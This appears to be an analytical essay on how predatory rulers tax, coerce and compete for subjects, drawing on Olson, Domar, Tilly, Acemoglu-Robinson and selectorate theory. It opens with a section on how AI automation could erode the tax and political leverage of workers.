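Total automation would hurt a government much more if it relied on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent. A 50 per cent tax on wages raises 30 per cent of output when workers receive 60 per cent of income, but only 2.5 per cent of output when they receive 5 per cent.

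### Who would buy what the machines make?

When a company dismisses workers, it bears only a tiny part of the harm it does to demand. If it saves 50,000 a year by dismissing one worker, the worker's reduced spending falls on hundreds of other businesses. This weakens the common objection that companies need customers, and people without wages cannot buy anything. The same problem stops a million people from sharing a night watch. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an argument by Falk and Tsoukalas that governments should tax automation because firms ignore the demand lost when they displace workers.

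A ruler with an encompassing interest would notice the loss but would not necessarily pay to prevent it. Suppose the ruler takes half of any increase in income and considers giving people 100 to spend. By Olson's reciprocal rule, it recovers the money only if the gift raises national income by at least 200. That might happen in a deep recession, when factories stand idle, but in normal times the ruler would lose money.

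Drago and Laine also point out that an economy can serve buyers other than ordinary consumers. Governments want weapons and territory, and the owners of AI companies may want to settle Mars. Businesses would sell to these buyers and to one another. As people lost income, they would lose their influence over what the economy made.

### Taxing the machines

If income moves from workers to machines, governments can tax the machines or their owners. While people remain the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood recommend a tax on consumption, which reaches people who live on profits as well as those who live on wages. They add that if AI systems later used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption, the government would have to tax AI capital directly.

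Korinek and Lockwood compare this second stage to harvesting. Taking more today leaves a smaller stock to grow, so people must weigh present consumption against future wealth. In a simple version of the model, the best yearly tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 per cent. At that rate, a stock of AI capital worth 1,000 would yield 40 in the first year. More patient people would take less at first in order to have more later.

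Economists disagree about when such taxes should begin. Korinek and Lockwood think that taxing computing equipment or robots in the first stage would discourage useful investment. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider moving to manual jobs, which could happen soon.

Taxing AI would also reduce the amount of AI available to tax. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), once the supply of AI responds to a tax on it, output falls to about 78 per cent of its untaxed level, and revenue is roughly 5 to 25 per cent lower than it would be if supply did not respond. A revenue-maximising ruler would therefore treat machines as Olson's rancher treats cattle, keeping taxes on them below the most damaging level and providing the electricity and legal protection their owners needed.

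These proposals explain how a government could support people who no longer work, but they do not give a selfish government a reason to do so. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that, in the short run, a tax on capital reduces inequality most if the government pays the proceeds to everyone as a basic income. The tax reduces inequality less if the money subsidises wages, and increases it if the money subsidises AI. A ruler that wanted only revenue would prefer whichever use enlarged its tax base most, and in a largely automated economy that would probably be the subsidy for AI.

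Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution makes people more dependent on the state. Today the government needs its citizens' taxes. If it collected its revenue from AI companies instead and paid everyone an income, citizens would rely more on its goodwill when it no longer had a financial reason to look after them.

### Votes and revolts

Voters could insist on a share of the revenue. In McGuire and Olson's model, the majority taxes below the revenue-maximising rate only because it also earns income in the market. If most voters earned almost nothing there, they would tax the machines at the revenue-maximising rate and divide the surplus among themselves. So automation would not impoverish a majority that really controlled the government, though the majority might not keep that control.

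Norway is the most encouraging example. It has saved its oil income in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and its people are among the most prosperous in the world. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, which few countries are. They cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not.

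This evidence is more hopeful for established democracies than Drago and Laine's argument as a whole might suggest. But even Norway gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, businesses and army. Its success does not show what would happen in a country whose government did not depend on its people for revenue or work.

Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections would continue but matter less. Officials would rely on AI systems to draft and carry out laws, and citizens would find it harder to understand or challenge what the government was doing. Companies that profited from automation could use their wealth to influence voters and politicians. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios, in which AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. For much of the transition, people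 would still have their votes and many of their jobs, and they might use them to slow it down. Competition makes this harder, though not impossible, because a country that held back alone could fall behind its rivals.

In an autocracy, people would have to rely on the threat of revolt, which Eibl and Hertog credit for Oman's clinics and schools. Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would last. A ruler who makes concessions out of fear can withdraw them when the fear passes, and AI could help the ruler detect plots early and put down uprisings with drones.

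Human security forces have also limited what rulers can do. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that badly mistreats the families from which it recruits them risks a coup. An autocrat with an automated army would still have to trust the engineers who maintained it, but they would be a far smaller group to keep content. Oman's ruler did not need his people's taxes, but his reliance on human soldiers gave him a reason to care for them. An oil ruler with an automated army would lose that reason.

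## Can people leave, and can rivals compete for them?

People who can neither vote a ruler out nor overthrow it may still be able to move themselves or their property out of its reach. This ability, called exit, limits how much a revenue-maximising ruler can gain by raising taxes. It gives no leverage to people who cost the ruler more than they pay in tax, because the ruler would be better off without them.

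### How exit changes the best tax rate

In the earlier model, people taxed at rate t produced a fraction 1 − t of their potential income, and the ruler's best rate was one half. Now suppose that a fraction t of the people also leaves. The remaining fraction, 1 − t, produces 1 − t of what it could, so revenue is proportional to t(1 − t)², which is largest when t is one third.

With public spending at 25, the whole population could produce 200. If the ruler sets the tax rate at one half, half the people leave, and the rest produce 50 and pay 25 in tax. At a rate of one third, a third leave, and the rest produce about 89 and pay about 30.

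The people who stay gain less than the lower rate suggests, because the ruler also spends less on public order. It receives a smaller share of a smaller population's income, so it cuts that spending from 25 to about 9. As a result, each person who stays keeps only about 5 per cent more than if nobody could leave. If public spending had not changed, each would keep 78 per cent more.

This calculation assumes that people consider only the tax rate when deciding whether to leave. If they also care about roads and courts, the ruler can persuade them to stay by providing more. Suppose that a neighbouring country has the government its people would choose for themselves, so the same population would keep 168.75 there, and that moving would cost them 60 in total. They will all leave unless the ruler lets them keep at least 108.75. It does this most profitably by spending about 42 and taxing at about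 35 per cent. The ruler's surplus falls from 25 to about 17, while its subjects keep more than twice the 50 they would have had with no way out, though they would gain less if the neighbouring country were governed worse.

### Governments that compete for residents

In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the American economist Charles Tiebout described how such competition might work among towns. Economists had doubted that a government could find out how much people would pay for public goods, because someone who pretends not to want a park can still use it if others pay. Tiebout answered that people reveal what they want from local government by choosing where to live. Families that value good schools move to towns that have them and charge high taxes, while other families move somewhere cheaper.

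His argument requires many towns and residents who know what each one offers and can move without expense or difficulty. It also assumes that people's incomes don't depend on where they live, as if everyone lived on dividends. These assumptions are roughly plausible for the suburbs of one city, but much less so for countries, where moving can mean learning a new language and finding a new trade.

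In Tiebout's model, towns try to reach the size at which services are cheapest, not to profit from their residents. If predatory rulers governed them, competition could still hold taxes down, since a ruler who took too much would lose taxpayers to one who took slightly less. With free movement and enough rulers, the rulers' surplus would shrink towards zero. Yarvin's proposal for many small states run for profit relies on this competition.

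Rulers can avoid competing for subjects, however. If two rulers both leave their people 50, nobody has a reason to move, and the rulers can preserve this arrangement by agreeing to return each other's runaways. Such an agreement is easier to maintain among a few rulers than among hundreds. A ruler can also offer newcomers good terms and change them later. A family that has spent its savings on one move cannot easily afford another, so its new ruler can raise its taxes once it has settled. The family therefore needs a credible commitment from the new ruler, as the merchant with the mill did.

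Land cannot leave. Suppose a ruler taxes each tenant farmer 5, and the tenants could move to equally good farms abroad at no cost. Landlords have to cut their rents by 5 to keep them, so the tenants are no worse off and the landlords bear the whole tax.

### Why merchants win more than landowners

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, use the difference between land and movable wealth to explain how parliaments began. They argue that a government in need of revenue may defer to taxpayers on policy to get them to pay more willingly. The more mobile their assets, the better the bargain taxpayers can get.

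Suppose a king plans a war that both cloth merchants and landowners oppose, and each group pays him 40 a year in tax. If he goes ahead, the merchants will move a quarter of their trade to foreign ports, which will cost him 10 a year. The landowners are just as angry, but they can't move their fields, so he can still collect 40 from them. If the war is worth 8 a year to him, he will give it up to keep the merchants' trade, but he would have fought it if only the landowners had objected.

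In Bates and Lien's model, particular groups can gain control over policy because they can take their business elsewhere. Others may have no say, and Bates and Lien present the model as an account of both the origins and the limits of democracy.

The English wool tax shows how narrow such consent can be. When Edward III's reign began in 1327, it was unsettled whether the king could tax wool with the merchants' consent alone or also needed Parliament's. Barnes writes in *The taxation of wool, 1327-1348* that Edward found this uncertainty useful because it gave him more ways to raise money and let him play one interest off against another. The merchants' consent did little for wool farmers, since merchants could recover some of the tax by paying them less.

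People with enough leverage to refuse a tax may use it to win exemptions for themselves, leaving everyone else exposed. The Scholars Strategy Network contrasts medieval France, where local magnates often resisted royal taxes or bargained them down, with England, where kings subdued the magnates early and drew them into national finances. This gave the English magnates a stake in the state's ability to collect taxes and in a parliament that could monitor it. France did not develop a central assembly as effective as England's. The French case does not refute Bates and Lien, because the magnates' power came from their hold over their own regions rather than from movable wealth.

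### The people who cannot go

When only some people can leave, how the others fare depends partly on whether the ruler can tax the two groups differently. Suppose that half the population responds to taxes by leaving, as in the first example, and the other half cannot move. A ruler that can set two rates taxes the mobile half at one third and the rest at one half, so people who cannot leave gain nothing from others' ability to leave. If the ruler has to tax everyone at the same rate, it raises the most revenue at about 42 per cent. Compared with two rates, a single rate therefore lowers the tax on people who cannot leave and raises it on people who can.

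Departures can also make things worse for those who remain. If a village of 20 households jointly owes 200 sacks of grain and five households leave, the others owe about 13 sacks each instead of 10. Russian peasant communities shared responsibility for taxes in this way in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Domar (1969) notes in *The Causes of Slavery* that the communities objected when members left, because the rest would be overburdened until the next census. The peasants who stayed had their own reason to want limits on movement.

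### Why scarce labour led to serfdom in the east

A ruler that loses revenue when people leave can either treat them better or stop them leaving. In the first example, exit cuts the ruler's surplus from 25 to about 9, so the ruler would pay up to about 16 a year for guards who kept everyone in.

For centuries, serfs across much of Europe owed work or payments to a lord and could not leave without the lord's permission. The Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, made workers scarce in both east and west. Over the following centuries, peasants in western Europe generally became freer, while those in much of the east lost the right to move.

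Domar explained why a scarcity of workers might lead to serfdom. Where good land is plentiful, a peasant family can farm for itself, so no landowner can get it to work for less than it would make alone. If it could grow 60 sacks on free land, a landlord whose fields are no better must let it keep all 60 and gets no rent. Even if the government gives all the land to landlords, they bid against one another for workers until the peasants keep nearly everything they grow. But if the family cannot leave and needs 30 sacks to live, its lord can take up to 30 of the 60. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, though any two can.

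He took the idea from Russian history, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. Moscow was fighting Poland-Lithuania, Sweden and the Crimean Tatars, and reportedly had more than 300,000 men under arms in one of Ivan the Terrible's wars. It could not pay such an army from taxes alone, so it gave its soldiers land and expected them to live on the work of the peasants there. But Moscow's conquest of the Volga, which began in 1552, opened up better soil, and many peasants moved there to escape high taxes, Ivan's oppression and Crimean raids.

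The estates in the centre of the country emptied, and landowners competed fiercely for the peasants who remained. Great lords could offer protection and privileges, which attracted many peasants away from the soldiers' estates. The lords therefore favoured free movement and the soldiers opposed it. After Ivan and a period of civil war had weakened the lords, the soldiers got the restrictions they wanted. The government also had a financial motive to restrict movement, because migration disrupted tax collection.

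Many landlords competed for these peasants, much as towns compete for residents in Tiebout's model. The peasants gained enough from this competition that the losing landlords pressed the state to end it.

Forcing people to stay can greatly reduce their output, but the person who holds them may still gain. Suppose a free worker produces 100 and earns 80, while a serf, who has less reason to work hard, produces 70 and costs 30 to keep. The landowner makes 20 from the free worker and 40 from the serf, so he keeps the serf, even though the country loses 30 in output. A ruler with an encompassing interest has more reason than a landowner to care about this loss. Domar allows, however, that urgent military needs may outweigh the loss, as they did for Moscow.

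### Why it did not return in England

Domar admits that his theory cannot predict when a government will help landowners stop their workers from leaving. The northern United States had plenty of land but mostly free family farms. England was harder for him to explain, because serfdom had declined there by 1300 and did not return after the Black Death made land plentiful again.

Domar suggested that English landowners could not unite because those who had lost many peasants wanted to attract workers from elsewhere, while those who had lost few wanted to stop people moving. He thought the laws made under Richard II to hold workers in place were half-hearted, and they failed. He also considered whether landowners had turned to sheep, which need few workers, but legal exports of English wool fell by 27 per cent between 1350 and 1400.

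Other scholars thought scarcity worked in the peasants' favour. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) contrasts Domar's view with that of the historian Michael Postan and the economic historians Douglass North and Robert Thomas, who argued that the scarcity of workers after the Black Death caused serfdom to decline. The two views describe different effects of the same shortage. A lord gains more by holding a worker, but the worker also gains more by running away to another lord or a town.

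The historian Brenner, in *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe*, argues that the balance of power between classes determines what a shortage of workers leads to, so population cannot decide the outcome. In his account, many western villages had long managed their fields together and had learned to resist their lords. Villages east of the river Elbe were newer and less well organised, so lords there could impose serfdom. Unlike Domar's theory, this explains why the same shortage had opposite results in east and west. But it is hard to test unless we can measure the peasants' strength before we know who won.

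Evidence from Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, supports part of Domar's case. In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie analysed data from 1757 on 11,349 serf villages and found that, on balance, lords used more coercion where land was more plentiful relative to workers. The effect was much larger when the analysis included animal labour, and it weakened as land became even more plentiful.

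All of these villages were already under serfdom, so the study shows how scarcity affected coercion where lords had the power to use it, but not why English lords lacked that power. The records also cover only a single year, so harsh lords may have driven people away and created some of the shortage themselves. The two pieces of evidence are consistent if a shortage of workers gives lords a motive to stop people leaving, and the lords' unity and influence over the state determine whether they can. The state may also have its own motive, and *Factor Proportions, Public Finances, and Property Rights on Labor Resources* (Pastore, 1990) reworks Domar's theory to include public finances.

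A modern state can stop people from leaving without relying on lords. About 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and August 1961, out of a population of about 18 million, and roughly half of them were under 25. About 30,000 left in July 1961. On 13 August the government closed the border in Berlin, which had been the easiest way out, and began to build the Berlin Wall. Better conditions might have persuaded some people to stay, but the wall let the government keep them in without improving anything.

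### When rulers compete by war

Rulers also compete for territory, so people can change rulers without moving. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) argues that Europe's national states grew out of wars over territory, although the rulers who fought them did not plan to create states.

Rulers who wanted to defeat their rivals needed money. In the short run they could conquer new land, sell what they owned or rob the rich. In the long run they needed lenders who would lend again and subjects who could pay taxes every year, so they gained a lasting interest in the growth of private wealth. To collect the taxes, they built up a staff of officials, police and accountants. When people resisted strongly, rulers conceded rights, assemblies and courts of appeal, which limited what rulers could do later.

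In 1522 Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 per cent interest to fight the emperor Charles V. By 1595 the French national debt was 300 million francs, and by 1715 it was about 3 billion, or roughly eighteen years of royal revenue. Taxes rose in wartime and rarely returned to their old level afterwards. In Britain they rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars.

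War therefore gave rulers reasons both to make their subjects richer and to take more from them. Much of what subjects paid for may also have been of little use to them. Tilly compares a government that provokes a war and then taxes its people for their defence to a gangster who charges merchants for protection against damage he himself threatens to do.

Some rulers at war took what they wanted from their subjects instead of bargaining with them. Kings often expected their soldiers and sailors to provide for themselves, so these men looted and raped civilians, and many became bandits or pirates when the fighting ended. Brandenburg-Prussia had a small population but tried to match the armies of much larger neighbours, which militarised much of German social life. Russia's wars led to serfdom. The historian Gerald Harriss finds that the Hundred Years' War led the kings of England and France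 to make similar demands on their subjects, but gave Parliament a central role in England and eventually strengthened absolute monarchy in France.

The kind of wealth each ruler could tax may be part of the explanation. Tilly observes that taxes on trade were generally cheaper to collect than taxes on land, and that England and Holland, with their commercial economies, raised large sums with small tax administrations. A ruler who depended on merchants and lenders had to keep them willing to pay. Moscow had little trade or industry, so it paid its soldiers in land, which was worth little to them unless peasants had to stay on it.

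An invasion sharpens this difference. A landowner cannot take his fields with him and needs the ruler's army to defend them, so he has little power to demand anything in return for his taxes. A merchant with ships can threaten to leave, which gives a king who needs his money reason to make concessions. But if the war looks hopeless, the merchant may leave no matter what the king offers. A ruler that expects to lose a province also has less reason to spare it, since the enemy cannot use what the ruler has already taken.

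Tilly calls his argument tentative and says the essay contains "no evidence worthy of the name". Successful states are also overrepresented in the record, because states that put too little effort into war usually disappeared. Many other rulers taxed and bargained for their wars and still lost, so looking only at survivors makes it easy to overestimate how often war led to strong and lawful government.

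Tilly also thought that this bargaining had weakened by the twentieth century. Great powers supplied many newly independent states with weapons and training, and sometimes guaranteed their borders, in return for commodities or a military alliance. The rulers of these states therefore did not have to bargain with their own people for an army, and the armed forces came to overshadow every other organisation in the country.

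## What does the ruler want besides revenue?

The kings Tilly describes taxed and borrowed to fight wars, so revenue was only a means to what they wanted. A ruler that values something else more may give up revenue to get it, and its subjects then lose some of the protection they got from its greed.

Much of Olson's argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximising business. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in a book review, which he later quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?*, that Stalin and Mao may have been maximising their personal power, or something stranger still. He also suspects that a stationary bandit may resist liberal reforms more fiercely than a roving one, because he has so much at stake and fears that richer and freer subjects would overthrow him.

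A ruler that loves power for its own sake violates Olson's assumption about motives. But a ruler that wants only money could also fear a freer society, because losing power would end its revenue. So Cowen's second point holds even if Olson is right about what rulers want.

### Stalin's wages

Olson thought Stalin fitted his theory well. In *Power and Prosperity*, published in 2000 after Olson's death, he argued that Stalin had found a way to collect far more than ordinary taxes could. The state took over industry and invested the receipts. It paid workers by the piece and charged high prices for necessities, so they gave up most of what they produced until they had earned enough to live on, and kept much more of what they produced after that. Woodruff (2001), reviewing the book, considers this account of Stalin one of its best parts but criticises the rest severely.

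Suppose a worker produces 10 an hour. Under a 50 per cent tax, he works eight hours, produces 80 and keeps 40. Now suppose the state pays him only 20 for those eight hours, which is just enough to live on, but lets him keep 9 of every 10 he produces afterwards. If he works two more hours, he produces 100 and takes home 38. He works longer and is slightly poorer, while the state gets 62 instead of 40.

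Econlib's *biography of mancur olson is now online* gives two reasons why people worked more under this system. They were poorer, so they could afford less leisure, and the low tax on extra output made another hour of work worthwhile. The state also took most from its ablest workers. Olson explains, in a passage quoted in The Mises Review's *New Light on Socialism* (2000), that skilled jobs could pay almost the same basic wage as unskilled ones. Able people still took them because they could produce more in their extra hours and keep most of what they produced in that time.

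Subjects had some protection in McGuire and Olson's model because the same tax rate applied to every hour of work. A ruler that can instead tax the first hours heavily and the last ones lightly can push people close to subsistence without making them idle. Olson thought this was practically impossible where the same laws apply to everyone. Woodruff replies that it is easy, since a tax on goods that take up a larger share of poor people's budgets has a similar effect.

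Between 1928 and 1937, nearly 30 per cent of Soviet national output moved from private consumption to investment and government purchases. A patient stationary bandit might well invest this heavily. Murrell and Olson (1991), in *The Devolution of Centrally Planned Economies*, found that planned economies did relatively well in the early post-war years and worse later. They argued that a dictator's encompassing interest first produced rapid growth, but that subordinates gradually learned to collude and hide information from the centre. Woodruff objects that ministries were already lobbying and colluding successfully under Stalin.

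High investment also fits a ruler who wanted power. Gregory (2004), in *The Political Economy of Stalinism*, compares the stationary bandit with a "selfish dictator", who uses resources to buy loyalty and tighten his control even when the economy suffers. The two are hard to tell apart because both would put trusted allies in charge of key industries. In an August 1929 letter to his deputy, Molotov, Stalin ordered the shooting of two or three dozen supposed wreckers in the finance ministry and state bank, and also discussed nickel coins, German credits, grain exports and two tractor factories.

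The purges of 1937–38 are harder to explain as a way to raise revenue. Stalin purged much of his military staff and many leading managers a few years before Germany invaded. Gregory quotes the economist Ronald Wintrobe, who thinks the purges were ruthless but rational because they replaced old Bolsheviks, loyal to the party or to one another, with an elite that Stalin had created. If so, Stalin accepted a weaker army and economy in return for more secure control of both.

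### Two famines

A famine kills taxpayers, so a ruler with a long horizon should want to prevent one. Suppose the grain that would keep a farm worker alive through the winter sells for 20 abroad, and the worker would bring the ruler a net 6 a year from next year. At a discount factor of 0.9, the future revenue from him is worth about 54, so the ruler should leave him the grain. The ruler would gain by taking it only if its discount factor were below about 0.77. Stalin ruled for twenty years after the famine of 1932–33, although he could not have known he would.

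Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2021) report in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* that the famine killed about seven million people, 40 per cent of them in Ukraine, even though Ukraine had produced enough food in 1932 to avoid a famine. Across the Soviet Union, a region's death rate in 1933 was unrelated to how productive its farms were, but it rose with the share of Ukrainians in the population, even outside Ukraine. The state took more grain from regions with more Ukrainians and left them less. Its limits on migration added to the deaths.

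They estimate that bias against Ukrainians explains up to 92 per cent of the famine deaths in Ukraine, and that about half of its total effect came through the state's grain collection plans. A ruler interested only in that year's grain would have based those plans on harvests, regardless of ethnicity.

The bias may still have served revenue in the long run. Another version of the study, *The political economic causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33*, found that areas with more Ukrainians had resisted the collective farms more strongly. It concludes that the evidence fits a regime that targeted Ukrainians to control grain production, not to exterminate them. If 100 households each deliver 6 units of grain a year, the state collects 600. If it starves ten of them and frightens the rest into delivering 7 each, it collects 630. A ruler with an encompassing interest could still choose such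 a policy, because only the total matters to the ruler.

Mao's Great Leap Forward is harder to reconcile with a competent revenue-maximiser, since it also ruined the tax base. From 1958 his government merged farms into huge communes and sent many farmers to make steel in backyard furnaces. Local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state based its grain collection on the inflated figures. By official figures, grain output fell from 200 million tonnes in 1958 to about 144 million in 1960. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million. In 1959 China still exported more than 4 million tonnes of grain, enough to feed 20 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each.

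Bad information explains part of this disaster. Mao wanted faster growth, and frightened officials told him he was getting it, as Papaioannou and van Zanden's account of dictators would predict. But in the summer of 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy to him directly. Mao dismissed Peng, started a campaign against people who agreed with him, and continued the policy. Changing course then would have meant conceding that a rival was right.

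Olson thought Mao's next upheaval, the Cultural Revolution, had helped the economy by removing interest groups that would otherwise have obstructed the reforms of Mao's successor, Deng Xiaoping. Woodruff replies that, if so, China should have had less inflation and wasteful investment than the Soviet Union under Brezhnev, but it had more. Even if Olson were right, the benefit would have been accidental and would tell us little about what Mao wanted.

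### When growth strengthens a ruler's rivals

A ruler's wish to keep power can harm its subjects even if it wants power only for the money. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, model a ruler that cares only about its future income. New technology or better laws would raise that income, but they would also disturb the country and make the ruler easier to replace. New industries may enrich its rivals or gather discontented workers in cities where it has few informers. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect.

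Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year and could collect 120 if it let people build railways. If it has no advantage over its challengers and allows the railways, it has an even chance of keeping power. If it blocks the railways, its chance falls to 30 per cent, because people can get them by replacing the ruler.

A more established ruler has loyal officers and knows where its enemies are. Suppose these advantages add 60 percentage points to its chance of survival if the country stays as it is, but only 20 points if railways disrupt it. The table multiplies each ruler's chance of survival by the revenue it would collect.

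| Ruler's position | Keeps power if it allows railways | Keeps power if it blocks them | Expected revenue if it allows them | Expected revenue if it blocks them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage over rivals | 50% | 30% | 60 | 30 |
| A moderate advantage | 70% | 90% | 84 | 90 |
| An overwhelming advantage | 100% | 100% | 120 | 100 |

Only a ruler of intermediate strength blocks the railways, because the weakest needs growth to survive and the strongest can allow it without fear of losing power. A ruler that is gradually becoming more secure may therefore turn against growth before favouring it again. This possibility does not arise in the earlier arguments about long horizons, which rest on the assumption that economic policy cannot change the ruler's risk of losing power.

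A ruler is also more likely to block growth if growth could reduce its other income, such as rents from serf estates. Similarly, the ruler with oil money preferred not to have schools.

Industrialists might offer to share their profits with the ruler in return for permission to build, but they could stop paying once they were rich enough to remove the ruler. The same commitment problem prevented subjects from buying better government with a yearly tribute.

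A foreign threat can change the decision. Suppose an enemy has a 20 per cent chance of conquering a country without railways and a 10 per cent chance of conquering one with them. The ruler with the moderate advantage can now expect about 76 if it allows railways and 72 if it blocks them. It allows them, because going without railways has become the greater danger to its rule.

### Railways and factories in Russia and Austria

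Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". The French Revolution had alarmed him and his officials, and they opposed large factories because they expected industrial workers to spread its ideas. Austria built its first steam railway only after he died in 1835, and the government remained hostile to industry until the revolutions of 1848.

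Nicholas I became tsar of Russia in 1825, as army officers attempted a revolt. His government built hardly any railways in his thirty-year reign. Officials feared that factories would concentrate rebellious workers in cities, that railways would let them travel and that education would turn people against the monarchy.

Acemoglu and Robinson use estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch to show how far both empires fell behind. The figures give industrial output per person, with Britain's level in 1900 set at 100.

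| Country | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16 | 64 | 115 |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 11 | 32 |
| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 |

British landowners accepted industrialisation even though it reduced the value of land. They could do so because the House of Lords protected their interests until the early twentieth century, they gave up power slowly, and many of them had money in trade. This suggests that a ruling class fears losing power more than losing income, since a class that keeps power can tax the new industries to make up its losses.

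Prussia's landowners, the Junkers, at first opposed factories in the east of the country because they feared socialism. After 1848 they allied with industrialists, which secured their political position and later won them protection for their crops. Germany then industrialised quickly.

Russia changed its policy after losing the Crimean War in 1856. Alexander II saw that an army without modern industry could not defend the country, so he built railways and freed the serfs. Industry grew fast, but so did unrest in the cities, as the tsars' officials had feared. That unrest led to the revolution of 1905.

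Russia's reversal is good evidence that policy had been holding industry back, because the country's land and people had not changed. It is weaker evidence about motive, since a new tsar had also come to the throne. Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of the history speculative and say it needs proper statistical tests. Nobody measured how secure these rulers felt, and if historians treat the Junkers' acceptance of factories as evidence that they felt secure, the theory will always seem to fit. The Junkers' security also came partly from an alliance they had chosen to make, and the model does not explain why the Russian nobility made no similar one.

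### Supporters who have to be paid

The ruler in McGuire and Olson's model keeps its whole surplus, but real rulers need soldiers, officials or voters to keep them in power. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, builds a theory on this need. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. It may be a few generals in a dictatorship or millions of voters in a democracy.

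Suppose a ruler has 100 to spend on keeping its supporters happy. It can divide the money among them or build a waterworks that is worth 1 to every person in the country. If it needs ten supporters, it can give each of them 10, and they will prefer the cash. If it needs a thousand, each would get only 0.1, so they will prefer the waterworks. At a hundred supporters, the two options are worth the same to each of them. A ruler that needs few supporters neglects public goods because private payments buy more loyalty for the same money. Leopold II relied on a small armed force in the Congo, and he governed it far more brutally than he could have governed Belgium.

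A ruler can pay its supporters less when the selectorate, the pool it can choose them from, is large compared with the coalition it needs. Suppose a place in the coalition is worth 10 a year under any ruler. If a ruler needs ten officers and can choose them from a thousand, an officer who helps a rebel take power has only about a 1 per cent chance of a lasting place under the rebel, worth 0.1 a year. Unless the rebel can pay a great deal at once, the officer will stay loyal for very little. If there are only twenty suitable officers, his chance is 50 per cent and his loyalty costs much more. A ruler whose supporters are easy to replace therefore has more left to spend on itself.

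A ruler that depends on a small coalition still has some encompassing interest. It has reason to build a road that brings in more tax than it costs, because that leaves more to share among its generals. But it also has reason to pay them in ways that damage the economy. Suppose a general wants 10 and would accept a flour monopoly worth that much instead of cash. If the ruler takes half of all income in tax, granting the monopoly saves it money as long as the country loses less than 20 in income, since the ruler then loses less than 10 in tax.

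The book's tests across many countries seemed to show very large effects. Moving from the smallest kind of coalition to the largest was associated with a 20 to 40 per cent reduction in adult illiteracy and nearly 13.5 more years of life expectancy.

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious error in these tests. The book's measure of coalition size came largely from standard democracy scores, so the two were closely correlated. To show that coalition size mattered separately, the tests had to hold democracy constant. But their method attributed everything the two had in common to coalition size, exactly as if the tests had not controlled for democracy.

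When Clarke and Stone corrected this, 33 of the 70 results they checked no longer supported the book. Of these, 28 were no longer statistically significant, and five were significant in the opposite direction. The original estimates were about three times too large for illiteracy and more than four times too large for life expectancy, where the corrected gain was about three years. Larger coalitions had been associated with higher government spending, but after the correction they were associated with lower spending.

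Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow et al., 2008), they ran new tests on 31 public goods and private benefits. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of them, and for 25 it explained more of the differences between countries than other aspects of democracy did.

These tests address the statistical objection better than they address doubts about the measure. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether the selectorate and the winning coalition are useful concepts in autocracies where formal institutions do not settle who takes power. A party congress may choose the leader on paper while a few generals actually decide. A measure that relies on formal rules could then give the wrong coalition size in the countries where the theory predicts the worst treatment. The evidence is therefore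 more convincing about the difference between democracies and dictatorships than about which dictators will treat their people well.

*Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) discusses some difficult cases from East Asia. The autocrats who invested in education in South Korea and Taiwan did not depend on winning fair elections. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the threat of communism influenced the rulers of both countries. If so, a ruler with few supporters to satisfy may still provide public goods when it needs a strong economy to survive.

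### What the surplus buys

Olson does not expect autocrats to stop taking once they are comfortable, because there is no natural limit to what they can consume. The pyramids, Versailles and Imelda Marcos's three thousand pairs of shoes were expensive, but he thinks most of the cost of autocrats comes from their desire for military power, international prestige and more territory. He notes that the Soviet Union's dictators used a large share of the country's total output to satisfy their own preferences.

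Taxpayers lose the same amount whether the ruler spends their money on a palace or an army. But an army may be used in a war that costs them much more. Suppose the country produces 100, the ruler takes half in tax, and it considers spending its surplus of 25 to conquer a province. The war would also destroy a fifth of the country's production, costing the ruler 10 in tax and its subjects another 10. If the ruler values the province at more than 35, it goes to war. It ignores its subjects' loss of 10 and counts soldiers' deaths only as lost revenue.

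Some ambitions give subjects more protection. A ruler that wants a modern army needs engineers, railways and healthy recruits, as Alexander II discovered. But it will favour the industries that serve its purpose. Prussia's government in the early nineteenth century took an interest in industry with military uses and did little to help other businesses. Such a ruler may make its country much more productive while its people remain poor, because it wants weapons more than consumer goods.

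A ruler may also want to destroy a group of people, even if it loses revenue by doing so. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, although it could have taxed them and was short of workers for much of the war.

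## What happens when a state is run for profit?

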